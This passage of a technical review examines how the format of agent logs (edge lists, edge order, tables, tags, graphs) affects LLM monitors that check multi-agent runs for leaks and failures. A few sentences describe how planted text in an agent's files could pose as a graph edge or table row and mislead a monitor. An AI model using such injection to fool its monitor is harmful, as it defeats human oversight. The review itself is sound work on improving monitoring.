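To test the effect of syntax, Herbst and colleagues wrote each edge list in four formats: the benchmark's own plain text, JSON, and code for two Python libraries, NetworkX and PyG. They then calculated the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the four formats for each task. The average was 3.45 percentage points for gpt-oss-120B, 5.41 for gpt-oss-20B, just under 6 for both Qwen models, 9.69 for the smaller G1 model, and 10.51 for the larger one. The gap between a model's best and worst formats is larger than this. On topological sorting, G1-7B scored 79% in the format it was trained on and 51% in PyG, while gpt-oss-120B scored between 97% and 100% in all four.

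Most of G1's spread came from PyG, which lists the starting nodes of all the edges in one long row and the end nodes in another. To see where an edge leads, the model has to find the position of its starting node in the first row and count to the same position in the second. PyG therefore changes the difficulty of the lookup as well as the style of the text, so the spread overstates the effect of style alone. gpt-oss-120B scored about 88% with each of the other formats.

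#### Fine-tuning and labels

Herbst and colleagues also renumbered the nodes of each graph at random, ten times. Renumbering shouldn't affect a model that works out the answer from the edges, but G1's accuracy changed more than Qwen's. One task requires splitting the nodes into two groups, and in the original data the first group was always numbered 1 to x and the second group had the remaining numbers. G1 could rely on that pattern, which the new numbering removed.

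G1's numerical answers varied less than Qwen's across random numberings, mostly because more of them were right. Fine-tuning made the models less sensitive to labels by this measure, but more sensitive to structure and syntax. A monitor fine-tuned on one graph format will probably do worse if the tracing software later changes that format, and a test on the training format would not reveal this.

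Switching to a larger model reduces the problem but slows responses. In the experiments, gpt-oss-120B took about 7 seconds per request on two processors, while Qwen-7B took under a second on one. A monitor that has to approve every action before it happens may need to use a small model, and layout matters most for small models.

### The order of the edges

Random shuffling is only one of many possible orders. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?*, compared it with orders that follow the graph. A breadth-first order starts from one node and lists edges level by level. A depth-first order follows one path as far as it goes before it returns to the next branch. Applied to the planner's run, they give:

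```
breadth-first    p0 -> a1,  p0 -> b1,  a1 -> a2,  b1 -> b2
depth-first      p0 -> a1,  a1 -> a2,  p0 -> b1,  b1 -> b2
```

The breadth-first list alternates between the agents, much like a transcript sorted by time. The depth-first list finishes A's branch before it starts B's, like a transcript that puts each agent's work in one block. Writing the graph as text therefore still requires a choice between interleaving the agents and separating them.

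Ge and colleagues mainly tested GPT-3.5, in a version from June 2023. These are its average scores over five styles of prompt:

| Task | Random order | Breadth-first | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a path between two nodes? | 78.4% | 89.4% | 85.2% |
| Is there a cycle? | 64.5% | 72.7% | 67.9% |
| Find the shortest path | 30.1% | 51.3% | 45.4% |
| Find a path that visits every node once | 31.5% | 42.9% | 52.4% |
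| Topological sorting | 46.9% | 55.4% | 63.2% |

Breadth-first and depth-first orders both beat the random order on every task. Two orders based on PageRank, which scores nodes by their importance in the graph, also beat the random order. No order was best for every task. Breadth-first was better for finding out whether two nodes are connected, and depth-first was better for topological sorting, the only task here with directed edges.

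The last row seems to conflict with G1-7B's insensitivity to shuffling on the same task, possibly because the lists were ordered differently. Herbst and colleagues' sorted list followed the nodes' numbers, whereas a depth-first list follows the dependencies. Perhaps only the depth-first list helps a model find a valid order, but this is a guess because the models and graphs also differed.

A model trained on graphs can still be sensitive to the order in which a graph is written. *GraphSOS* (2025) gives an example with GraphGPT, a model trained on large graphs whose nodes contain text. When asked to classify a paper in a citation network, GraphGPT answered correctly with the papers and citations in one order and incorrectly with the same ones in another. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but a monitor that behaved this way could clear or flag the same email depending on the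 order in which a program printed the edges.

### Distance between linked nodes

Ge and colleagues suspected that the effect of order comes from the way models handle position. Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) worked out one such mechanism in detail in *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*. It involves attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. For each pair of tokens, the model compares two lists of numbers, a query from the later token and a key from the earlier one, and the more closely they match, the more attention the later token gives the earlier one.

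Many models encode position by rotating these lists, a method called rotary positional embedding. It splits each list into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly and others slowly. When two tokens are close together, most of their pairs still line up. As the distance grows, more of the faster pairs fall out of line and the match gets weaker, even if the contents of the tokens fit well. Loveland and colleagues estimate the share of the original match that survives at a distance of δ tokens as

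r(δ) ≈ 1 − (ln δ + γ) / ln b.

Here γ is about 0.577, and b is a model constant that sets how slowly the slowest pairs rotate. The approximation holds when δ is much larger than 1 and much smaller than b. With b = 10,000, each doubling of the distance removes another 7.5 percentage points.

Suppose two linked events have one other event between them. If each event takes 10 tokens, the linked events start 20 tokens apart and r is about 0.61. If each takes 500 tokens, they start 1,000 tokens apart and r is about 0.19. For a model with b = 1,000,000, r would be higher, at about 0.74 in the first case and 0.46 in the second. The formula also assumes that the match is spread evenly over the fast and slow pairs. A model that keeps most of the match in the slow pairs would lose less than the formula predicts.

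Rearranging the nodes helps only up to a point. The bandwidth of a graph is the largest gap between linked nodes in the best possible order:

B(G) = min over orders π of max over edges (u, v) of |π(u) − π(v)|.

If a planner starts 30 agents, at least one of them must be at least 15 places from the planner in any list, even with the planner in the middle. Every linear extension puts the planner before all 30 agents, so at least one is at least 30 places away. With about τ tokens per node, the distance in tokens is roughly τ times the number of places, so long node texts and wide graphs make each other's effects worse.

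#### Do models make errors for this reason?

Loveland and colleagues simulated queries and keys for 3,000 random graphs of 30 nodes each and found that attention between linked nodes fell by up to half as the distance between them grew. They then gave Qwen2.5-3B parts of real citation networks, with each paper's topic and neighbours written out, and asked for the most common topic among one paper's neighbours. Because the topics were given, the model only had to find the neighbours and count their topics.

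They measured how highly the model's attention ranked those neighbours when it gave its answer. The ranking got worse with distance, and it got worse faster in the cases that the model answered incorrectly. This is a correlation, so they also intervened. Their method, GaLA, raises attention between tokens that belong to nearby nodes in the graph and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They tried it on the labelled task and on the more realistic one of classifying a paper from its own text and its neighbours' texts. On the Cora citation network, the results were:

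| Task and model | Random order | Breadth-first | Breadth-first with GaLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' labels, Qwen2.5-3B | 82.9% | 83.3% | 90.4% |
| Neighbours' labels, Ministral-3B | 71.3% | 69.3% | 87.9% |
| Neighbours' labels, Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4% | 92.4% | 93.2% |
| Papers' texts, Qwen2.5-3B | 64.9% | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Papers' texts, Ministral-3B | 55.6% | 56.2% | 56.7% |
| Papers' texts, Qwen2.5-7B | 67.5% | 68.2% | 69.0% |

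The gains on the labelled task support the explanation, at least for small models. The larger Qwen model had much less to gain. When the models read the papers' texts, the differences were often smaller than the margins of error, though the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 5 points on another network, PubMed. A model can often identify a paper's topic from its text, without the graph. Agent logs may be similar, since an email that quotes a merger plan is suspicious whatever the edges are. In the planner's run, however, the log doesn't contain the email's text, so the monitor can use only the connections.

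Switching from random to breadth-first order changed little on Cora, in contrast to Ge and colleagues' results with GPT-3.5. Letting the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reason step by step raised the score on the neighbours' labels from 83.3% to 94.2%, but took more than 20 times as long. On the papers' texts it lowered the score to 62.3%. GaLA needs access to the model's internals, so a monitor that runs on another company's model through an ordinary text interface can't use it.

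### Stronger models and questions about paths

Many of these results come from old or small models. The more recent *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 24 classic graph problems, with more than 100,000 examples in four representations: ordinary language, structured language, adjacency lists and matrices. The best representation depended on the model and on the graph's size, density and shape. The strongest reasoning models were less sensitive to the choice of representation, but it still affected them.

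Density matters for agent logs because whoever builds the graph partly controls it. If one agent produces 100 events in a row, a graph of the immediate links has 99 edges. If each event instead has an edge from every earlier event, which is how Palumbo and colleagues treat a model's history, the graph can have up to 4,950. With the longer list, the model can answer a question about a path by looking up a single edge, but it has to find that edge among thousands. Xu and colleagues' result suggests that the best text format may also differ between the two graphs.

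Whether the secret could have reached the email depends on reachability, or whether a path leads from one node to another. The benchmark *GraphNIAH* (2026) includes yes-or-no reachability questions about real-world graphs, in connected parts of size 100 to 250. At low reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78.7% correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol 73.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna 59.6%. Random guessing would score about 50%. Gemini's score fell from 86.8% at the smallest size to 64.3% at the largest. The samples are small. GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 89 questions, so its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 81%. More reasoning effort would probably help, but these scores are poor given that a short program can answer every such question correctly.

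Some evidence also suggests that models work out dependencies from ordinary text without a graph. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, studied problems in logic, mathematics and code whose steps form a directed graph without cycles. They trained small programs, called probes, to predict features of that graph from a language model's internal activity. The probes could partly recover how deep a step was, how far apart two steps were and whether one relied directly on the other, and they did better with larger models.

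If a model already represents these links when it reads a flat transcript, a separate graph would add less. But probes show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The dependencies in these problems also belong to a single line of reasoning, whereas in a concurrent run the model would have to separate the interleaved events of several agents.

### What carries over to agent graphs

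The lines of a dependency graph have to be written in some order, even though the order has no meaning, and there are more possible orders than for a transcript. The planner's run can be written as a transcript in six orders (its linear extensions), but its four edges can be listed in 24, because an edge list doesn't have to keep each agent's events in sequence.

Any effect of edge order is thus a source of error that the graph introduces. An evaluator can test for it much as they would with transcripts, by shuffling the edges and renaming the events. If the monitor's verdict changes, reporting the result for only one layout would be misleading, because another layout might change whether the graph or the flat transcript performs better.

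Event names can affect a monitor's conclusions. If a program numbers the events by timestamp, the planner's run becomes events 1 to 5, with the secret read as event 2 and the email as event 5. A monitor could then conclude from the numbers that the read came first and might have influenced the email, the same mistake it could make when reading a transcript. Names such as a1 and b2 show the order of each agent's events without implying an order between agents. They also identify the agent behind each event, so a monitor that does well with them may be relying on the names more than on the edges.

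The results on neighbours suggest keeping together the edges that a question needs. To trace an email backwards, a monitor needs to know what each event relied on, so a builder could group the edges by the later event:

```
b2  relied on  b1
b1  relied on  p0
a2  relied on  a1
a1  relied on  p0
```

This is an inference from other tasks. The adjacency list did poorly on topological sorting, which is a reason to test it before relying on it.

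These experiments are least comparable to agent logs where the nodes' contents matter. In most of them, a node is a number or a short name, whereas an agent's event may be a file of several thousand tokens. Putting each event's text next to its edges leaves the edges far apart, while listing all the edges at the end means the monitor has to connect each short name in the list to a long text much earlier. The papers in Loveland and colleagues' citation networks are the nearest equivalent, but classifying a paper by topic is easier than deciding whether an agent leaked something.

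The benchmark graphs are also correct and complete, whereas a graph built from a log may lack the edge through a shared file. The text in benchmark nodes is harmless, while an agent's files and emails may come from an attacker. A document could contain a line such as "b2 relied on b1" with false names, and a monitor that receives everything as one text might mistake it for part of the graph.

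## Experiments on event tables, tags and prompt format

An event table keeps each event's text and its links to other events in the same row, so the monitor doesn't have to match short names in a list of edges to long texts elsewhere. It is also the easiest structured format to produce, because a program can often make one by splitting each log entry into columns. Tags serve a similar purpose in running text by marking each event with its agent, time or type.

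Most experiments on tables use statistics, technical standards or database results. They show how well models read rows and columns in general, but none involves concurrent agents.

### Markdown, CSV, JSON and HTML

*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) describes two early studies that found large effects of format. Sui and colleagues (2024) found that the choice of format, such as HTML, XML, JSON or YAML, significantly affected how well models understood a table's structure. He and colleagues reported that prompt formatting alone could change performance by up to 40%.

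The effects in newer comparisons are mostly smaller. Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, wrote 1,089 synthetic tables in six formats and put questions about them to five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *TeleTables*, used 500 multiple-choice questions about tables from telecom standards, and took the majority answer from 16 attempts. The main results were:

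| Test | CSV | Markdown | JSON | HTML | LaTeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tables, average of five models | 80.8% | 81.0% | not tested | 81.2% | 77.7% |
| Tokens per synthetic table | 149 | 217 | not tested | 392 | 227 |
| Telecom tables, Qwen3-32B | not tested | 90.4% | 90.4% | 92.0% | not tested |
| Telecom tables, gpt-oss-120B | not tested | 90.2% | 91.0% | 91.4% | not tested |
| Telecom tables, Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | 80.2% | 80.0% | 79.8% | not tested |
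| Tokens per telecom table | not tested | 707 | 893 | 1,224 | not tested |

HTML used more than twice as many tokens as CSV for a gain of 0.4 points. LaTeX scored lower partly because models more often gave answers that the scoring program couldn't parse. However, the way Kim and colleagues chose questions may hide some differences. They kept a question only if two small models agreed with GPT-5-mini's answer, which probably removed many hard ones. On HiTab, a set of real tables with nested headers, the models averaged only about 29%, and LaTeX came within 0.3 points of HTML.

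Two studies of question answering on long documents also found small differences in accuracy between HTML and Markdown. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), 7 of 11 agents answered more questions correctly with HTML than with Markdown, generally by modest margins. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) reports that accuracy was similar for the two formats and that Markdown used 8–17% fewer tokens.

The choice of format matters more for weaker models. McMillan asked 11 models to write database queries from a description of the database. Average accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown, and 72.3% with both JSON and a compact format called TOON. The difference between formats was not statistically significant. The gap between the best and worst format was 1.8 to 5.4 points for the three strongest models and 9.8 to 20.1 points for the five open models. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, scored 71% with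 Markdown but 51% with JSON. Herbst and colleagues found a similar pattern for graph syntax.

None of these newer comparisons included XML. HTML is the closest substitute, since it also puts tags around every cell.

### What a row costs

Nandakishore (2026), in *JTON*, counted the tokens in 20 events from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each record names who did what to which project, so it looks much like a row in an agent log. Dividing the totals by 20 gives:

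| Format | Tokens per event |
|---|---|
| JSON with line breaks and indents | 69 |
| YAML | 59 |
| Compact JSON | 48 |
| Markdown | 40 |
| CSV | 34 |

CSV and Markdown save tokens by naming the columns only once, at the top. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found slightly higher accuracy with JSON, which repeats the column names in every record. Its analysis suggests that a header mentioned only once becomes harder to use as the table grows.

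For agent logs, the saving is often too small to justify that risk. If an event contains a file of 2,000 tokens, switching from compact JSON to CSV saves about 14 tokens, or 0.7%. The saving matters more when the table leaves out file contents and has thousands of short rows.

More aggressive compression can lower accuracy. In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) gave agents their tool descriptions and tool results in TOON or another compact format, TRON. They tested five open-weight configurations on four benchmarks. TRON reduced a configuration's average token use by up to 27%, while changes in accuracy ranged from a 3-point gain to a 14-point loss. Qwen3-32B with reasoning off had both the largest reduction in tokens and the largest loss of accuracy. With TOON, Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy fell from 89% to 53% on one set of function-calling tests but rose 13 points on another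 benchmark. These agents were choosing tools rather than judging a record, but a monitor would also have to read the compact text.

A model can use more tokens on a shorter file. In part of McMillan's study, the agents searched the database description with a text-search tool. On average, they used 38% more tokens with the TOON file than with the YAML file, even though the TOON file was about 25% smaller. Each match returned denser text, and some models tried several search patterns from familiar formats before finding one that worked. A monitor that searches a long log could have the same trouble with an unusual table format.

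Compact formats can also make it harder to see where one value ends. Kutschka and Geiger cite work by Alshaer, who found that an attacker's text could pass for extra fields in TOON because the format lacks explicit delimiters. Planted text could similarly pass for a row about another agent in an event table, or for an edge in a graph. JSON puts text values in quotation marks and escapes line breaks, which keeps the planted text inside its field, though a model could still misread it.

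### Labels and links

Models find single values reliably but have more trouble when a question combines conditions. Nandakishore asked ten models questions about tables of 20 to 25 rows. With JSON, they answered 95.7% of simple look-ups correctly, but 52.9% of questions that required filtering rows and 51.4% of those that required counting. JTON, the compact format that Nandakishore invented, gave almost the same results. Ezzakri and colleagues' best model, Qwen3-32B, answered 92.4% of counting questions correctly, but its accuracy also fell from 94.7% on direct look-ups to 62.5% on questions with several criteria.

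This suggests a distinction between two kinds of column. A labelling column gives a property of its own row, such as the agent's name. A linking column names another row, such as the event that supplied a file's contents. Here is the variant of the running example in which agent B reads A's summary before it sends the email:

| event | time | agent | action | file | previous | source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
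| p0 | 10:00:00 | planner | start A and B | | | |
| a1 | 10:00:02 | A | read_file | merger_plan.txt (secret) | p0 | |
| b1 | 10:00:03 | B | find_contact | | p0 | |
| a2 | 10:00:06 | A | write_file | summary.txt | a1 | |
| r | 10:00:07 | B | read_file | summary.txt | b1 | a2 |
| b2 | 10:00:08 | B | send_email | | r | |

The last two columns are links. "Previous" names the event before this one in the same agent's work, or the event that started the agent. "Source" names the write that supplied what the agent read. With them, the monitor can trace the secret in three look-ups:

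1. The event before b2 is r.
2. The source of r is a2.
3. The event before a2 is a1, which read the secret file.

Without the links, each step becomes a search with several conditions:

1. Find B's rows that are earlier than b2. These are b1 and r, and r read summary.txt.
2. Find the rows that wrote to summary.txt before r, and take the latest. This is a2, by agent A.
3. Find A's rows that are earlier than a2. One of them, a1, read the secret file.

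The results by question type suggest that a monitor would make fewer mistakes with the links, though neither study tested linking columns. Even with links, if each look-up succeeded 95.7% of the time and errors were independent, a chain of three would succeed about 88% of the time and a chain of 20 about 42%. Clearing an email also takes more work than flagging one, because a single path to the secret is enough to raise suspicion, but to rule out a leak the monitor has to follow every link back to its end.

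If each agent does one thing at a time, a program can fill in the "previous" column from the agent, the time and the planner's start event, so that column only saves the reader work. The other linking column, "source", may add new information about which version of summary.txt B read, so an experiment that adds both columns could change the information as well as the layout.

### Tags that give a meaning

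In *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) tested tags on company policy documents whose authors had marked some requirements with red text or highlighting. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to list the requirements the author had singled out. With plain text, which loses the colours, the F1 score was 0.075. In a later test on 79 documents, tags that gave only the formatting, such as the colour red, produced a score of 0.597. Adding a tag for what the formatting meant, such as "critical warning", raised the score to 0.667.

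Most of the gain came from keeping the colours, which plain text had lost. The tags for meaning helped in 13 documents, hurt in 4 and made no difference in the other 62. The task also suited these tags, since a "warning" tag nearly answers a question about which requirements the author emphasised.

A tag marking merger_plan.txt as secret would be a fair addition to an agent log if it came from the company's own file permissions, but a tag marking the email as suspicious would do part of the monitor's job. Zhao and colleagues also found that removing the tags for bold text had almost no effect, probably because bold was common. Tagging every event may likewise do little to draw attention to the ones that matter.

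### Event logs from overlapping cases

Process mining is the study of business processes through the event logs of the software that runs them. Each log row usually records an activity, a time and a case, such as one traffic fine. A city handles many fines at once, so rows from different cases interleave in the log, much like rows from concurrent agents.

In *Abstractions, Scenarios, and Prompt Definitions for Process Mining with LLMs* (Berti, Schuster and van der Aalst, 2023), the logs were too large for GPT-4 to read whole, so the researchers gave it one of two summaries:

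- A directly-follows graph lists pairs of activities in which the second comes immediately after the first in the same case, with a count. In a log of Italian traffic fines, "Create Fine" led directly to "Send Fine" 103,392 times and to "Payment" 46,952 times.
- A list of variants groups the cases that went through the same sequence of activities, and gives the number of cases in each group.

They used four public logs, covering traffic fines, travel expenses, sepsis treatment and medical training, and rated GPT-4's answers as useful, partly useful or not useful. Both summaries, the directly-follows graph and the variants, were enough for GPT-4 to describe the process in every log. When asked for anomalies, it gave satisfactory answers for the fines and expenses but not for the two medical logs. The variants worked better for explaining delays because they made repeated work easier to see.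 For example, 100 steps from "rejected" back to "submitted" in a directly-follows graph could mean that 100 expense claims each came back once or that 10 claims each came back ten times, while the variants show which of these happened.

The study didn't test raw rows, so it can't show whether the summaries were better than a table of events. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones can read much longer logs.

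Both summaries describe typical behavior, but a monitor often needs to detect something that happened only once. If each agent is a case, the directly-follows graph of the shared-file run has one read_file node for both A's read of the secret and B's read of the summary, so the graph would be the same if B had opened an unrelated file. *Leveraging Large Language Models (LLMs) for Process Mining (Technical Report)* (2023) suggests leaving out the less frequent variants when the list is too long for the model. That works for finding common delays, but one of the omitted variants could contain a leak that happened once.

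Another difficulty is that an event may belong to several cases. *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (2026) describes how a program that forces each event into one case may copy an event into several cases or interleave unrelated work. In the running example, the planner's start event has to appear twice if each agent is a case, and A's events mix with B's if the whole run is one case.

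Object-centric logs avoid this because each row can list everything the event involved. In an example from *An ER-Model-Based Framework for Case Notion Selection in Object-Centric Processes* (2026), a single event refers to two orders, a package and two items. In the agents' table, the row for r would list both agent B and summary.txt. The shared file name would connect r to a2, but the reader would still have to work out which write supplied what B read.

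None of these experiments on tables, tags or business logs tested whether an event table helps a monitor judge agents, though some monitors already use records of this kind. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records typed events in time order, such as an agent starting, a model call or a tool call. Small neural networks flag unusual runs, and a language model then looks for the first agent that introduced the problem. In a concurrent run, two agents may go wrong independently, and which one counts as first would then depend only on timing.

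## One set of agent logs in several representations

The closest direct test of input formats is by Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They asked three language models to attribute failures using the same agent logs presented as a flat transcript, a grouped transcript and two kinds of graph. The agents in the logs took turns. All three models did better with more structure than with the raw log, but some of the gains amount to three or four runs, and the largest may come from numbering the steps.

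### The Who&When benchmark

The logs come from Who&When, a benchmark that *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced. It contains 184 failed runs of two kinds:

- In the 126 algorithm-generated runs, software called CaptainAgent put together a team of agents for each task.
- The 58 hand-crafted runs come from Magentic-One, a team that people designed, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, open files and run code.

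Sun, Li and colleagues report in *Scope Delineation Before Localization* that the algorithm-generated runs average 8.72 steps, while the hand-crafted runs average 50 and some exceed 130.

For each run, annotators marked one agent and one step as responsible. The step is meant to be the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Random guessing picks the right step about 19% of the time and the right agent about 29% of the time in the algorithm-generated runs, compared with about 4% and 12% in the hand-crafted ones.

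In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 runs and considered the error label uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the agents had tried several plans one after another, and each plan had its own possible error. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. Agents could also share responsibility, as in one run where the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. GPT-5 named the labelled step 53% of the time when the label was firm and 7% when it was uncertain. A model can therefore be marked wrong for a defensible answer.

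### From raw log to adaptive graph

Here is a short invented run of the kind Who&When contains, in which the final answer is wrong:

```
step 0  Planner     Find the year the museum opened, then its age in 2025.
step 1  Searcher    Opens the museum's history page.
step 2  Searcher    Reports 1912, the year construction began.
step 3  Calculator  2025 - 1912 = 113
step 4  Checker     The subtraction is correct. Final answer: 113.
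```

The decisive error is step 2, where the Searcher took the start of construction for the opening.

Bakish and colleagues started with the raw log, one transcript with the steps in order. To produce their structured log, a program groups consecutive steps by the same agent and leaves the text unchanged. In the museum run, it would join only steps 1 and 2.

For the influence graph, a language model keeps those groups as nodes and adds four fields to each: a summary, the input, the output, and whether the agent produced that output itself or passed it on. The model also draws an edge wherever a later node reused earlier work "in a way tied to what went wrong". Each edge has a note on what the later node inherited and another on the effect. Leaving out most of the fields, the museum run becomes:

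```
nodes
A  step 0      Planner     output: a request for the museum's age
B  steps 1, 2  Searcher    output: 1912 as the opening year
C  step 3      Calculator  output: 113
D  step 4      Checker     output: 113 as the final answer

edges
B -> C   inherited: 1912 as the opening year
         effect: worked out the age from the wrong year
C -> D   inherited: the figure 113
         effect: checked the subtraction but not the year
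```

The graph also keeps plain links between neighbouring nodes, to show the order of execution.

The adaptive influence graph has a more elaborate builder. A language-model agent starts from an empty graph and uses tools to read or search the log and to add, change or delete nodes and edges. It decides for each run how many steps belong in a node. In the full version, each node is the task, a coordinating turn, a working turn or the final answer. A critic then uses code to check that the graph is connected, has no cycles, and has one starting node and one final node. It also compares the nodes' descriptions with the log. A refiner makes small repairs, and the critic and refiner repeat this process for up to three rounds.

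There are also two kinds of reader. The single-call reader answers from one prompt containing the representation and the raw log. The exploring reader starts with the graph and uses tools to open parts of the log. It picks a suspicious node and follows the edges backwards, moving the blame to an earlier node only if the log confirms the error that the edge describes. In the museum run, it could go from the Checker to the Calculator to the Searcher, then read steps 1 and 2 to decide which to blame.

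### The scores

Bakish and colleagues compared the representations on the algorithm-generated runs, without showing the models the correct answer to each task. In each column below, one model did all the work. The main figure is step accuracy, with agent accuracy in brackets:

| Representation | Opus 5 | Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 46.40% (67.20%) | 20.63% (61.90%) | 19.84% (62.70%) |
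| Structured log | 48.80% (63.20%) | 48.41% (60.32%) | 45.24% (62.70%) |
| Influence graph | 52.00% (70.40%) | 49.60% (66.40%) | 51.20% (64.00%) |
| Adaptive graph, single call | 50.40% (64.80%) | not reported | not reported |
| Adaptive graph, exploring reader | 55.20% (71.20%) | 53.97% (67.46%) | 53.17% (65.08%) |

Step accuracy rose by 8.8 points for Opus 5 and by about 33 points for the two weaker models when they used the explored graph instead of the raw log. Most of the weaker models' gain came from the grouping alone. Agent accuracy changed much less. For Opus 5, it fell from 67.20% to 63.20% with the structured log, even though step accuracy rose.

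When Opus 5 read the adaptive graph in one prompt, it did slightly worse than with the simpler influence graph. The adaptive graph's more elaborate builder improved results only when the model could explore the graph. Bakish and colleagues conclude that the representation and the way of reading it should be designed together.

### Gains of three and four runs

A content filter blocked one log for Opus 5, leaving 125. The model's step accuracy corresponds to 58 correct runs with the raw log, 61 with the structured log, 65 with the influence graph and 69 with the explored adaptive graph.

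The usual standard error for a share p of n runs is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.464 × 0.536 / 125) ≈ 0.045.

The 95% margin is about twice that, so the raw-log score could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 55%. This margin is too wide for comparing representations, because they were all tested on the same runs. Runs that are easy or hard in every representation cancel out, so a comparison of two depends only on the runs where the monitor was right with one and wrong with the other.

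Three more runs were right with the structured log than with the raw log, and the influence graph added four more. The evidence for each gain is strongest if no runs changed from right to wrong. Even then, if the layouts were equally good, all three changes would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, and all four would do so an eighth of the time. The five-run fall in agent accuracy with the structured log could also be chance.

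The full gain of 11 runs is harder to judge because the published scores don't show how many runs improved and how many got worse. A difference that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if 18 runs improved and 7 got worse, but about 14% of the time if 28 improved and 17 got worse.

Results also change when a model repeats the same task. Ma and colleagues ran each prompt three times, and step accuracy had a spread of roughly 2 to 4 points across the repeats, about the size of each of Opus 5's gains. Bakish and colleagues give one score per condition. Elsewhere in their paper, they discount a difference of this size. Showing the models the correct answer lowered the adaptive graph's scores by up to four runs, which they describe as "within sampling noise at these sample sizes".

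All three models did better with the influence graph than with the structured log, by about four runs for Opus 5, one for Sonnet 4 and seven for DeepSeek V3.2. This agreement is some evidence that the graph helps, but the models were tested on the same runs, so any quirks in those runs could affect every result.

Grouping helped the weaker models. Sonnet 4 went from 26 correct runs to 61, and DeepSeek V3.2 from 25 to 57. Chance can't plausibly explain gains that large, regardless of how the runs overlap.

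### Why grouping helped the weaker models so much

Grouping hardly changes these logs. The runs average 8.7 steps, and the influence graphs, which use the same groups, average 7.5 nodes. Joining about one pair of steps per run seems unlikely to more than double a model's score.

A likelier explanation is that only the structured log numbered the steps. Bakish and colleagues don't print their raw-log prompt, but Opus 5's raw-log scores are identical to its scores for All-at-Once, the original benchmark's method of giving the model the whole transcript in one prompt. The example in the All-at-Once prompt labels each entry with only an agent's name, so the model must count the entries to give a step number. The printed graphs list the step numbers in every node, and the structured log has the same nodes, so it very probably had the numbers too.

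Ma and colleagues had already measured what numbering does. They gave GPT-4o the All-at-Once prompt, including the correct answer to the task, and then the same prompt with a label such as "[Step 3]" before each entry. The results look much like the effect of grouping:

| Change | Model | Step accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbering the steps | GPT-4o | 15.28% to 40.47% | 55.16% to 58.73% |
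| Grouping the steps | Sonnet 4 | 20.63% to 48.41% | 61.90% to 60.32% |
| Grouping the steps | DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.84% to 45.24% | 62.70% to 62.70% |

Numbering the steps in the log stopped GPT-4o from naming steps beyond its end, which it had done in 20.6% of the algorithm-generated runs. On the hand-crafted runs, numbering raised its step accuracy from 6.04% to 20.69%, but its agent accuracy fell slightly.

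The raw-log scores suggest a counting problem. Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 named the right agent about 62% of the time, more than twice as often as random guessing, yet their step accuracy was close to chance. These runs average between three and four agents, so each agent has only two or three steps. A model that named an agent and then picked one of that agent's steps at random would probably have done as well.

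Before asking the model to find the fault, Sun and colleagues told it to pay special attention to certain agents and steps, which in one condition they had picked at random. GPT-4o's step accuracy was 31.75% with the random hints, against 13.53% for All-at-Once. DeepSeek-V3's rose from 19.84% to 27.78%. Random hints contain no information about the fault, but each one correctly pairs an agent with a step number, which could help the model count steps. Sun and colleagues suggest instead that the logs are so short that the hints easily include the faulty step, but that alone wouldn't help a model choose among the hinted steps.

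ResearAI's *A2P* asks the model to infer the cause of a failure, propose a correction and predict what would have followed. Its code page reports 47.46% step accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs, against 16.67% for All-at-Once. The page attributes the gain to this causal reasoning, though it also lists explicit step numbers as part of the prompt.

Step numbering could also explain part of the result that best supports graphs. When the fault was at step 5 or later, Sonnet 4 found it 10.8% of the time with the raw log and 40.5% with the explored adaptive graph. Bakish and colleagues think the graph helps the reader trace later consequences back to their origin, but a model that has to count steps is also more likely to lose its place further down the log. Of Sonnet 4's wrong answers on the raw log, apparently counting only these later faults, 76% still named the right agent, which fits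 either explanation.

The most important condition missing from the experiment is a numbered flat transcript, which would separate the effects. The numbers presumably help Opus 5 less because it can count nine entries reliably, which would explain why its raw-log score was close to its structured-log score.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted Opus 5 directly with the transcripts and obtained 50.79% step accuracy (32 of 63 algorithm-generated runs). GPT-5.6 Terra reached 52.38%. These scores, obtained without a graph, are about level with those from Bakish and colleagues' influence graph. But they come from half as many runs and a different prompt, so they mainly show how much a flat-log baseline can vary.

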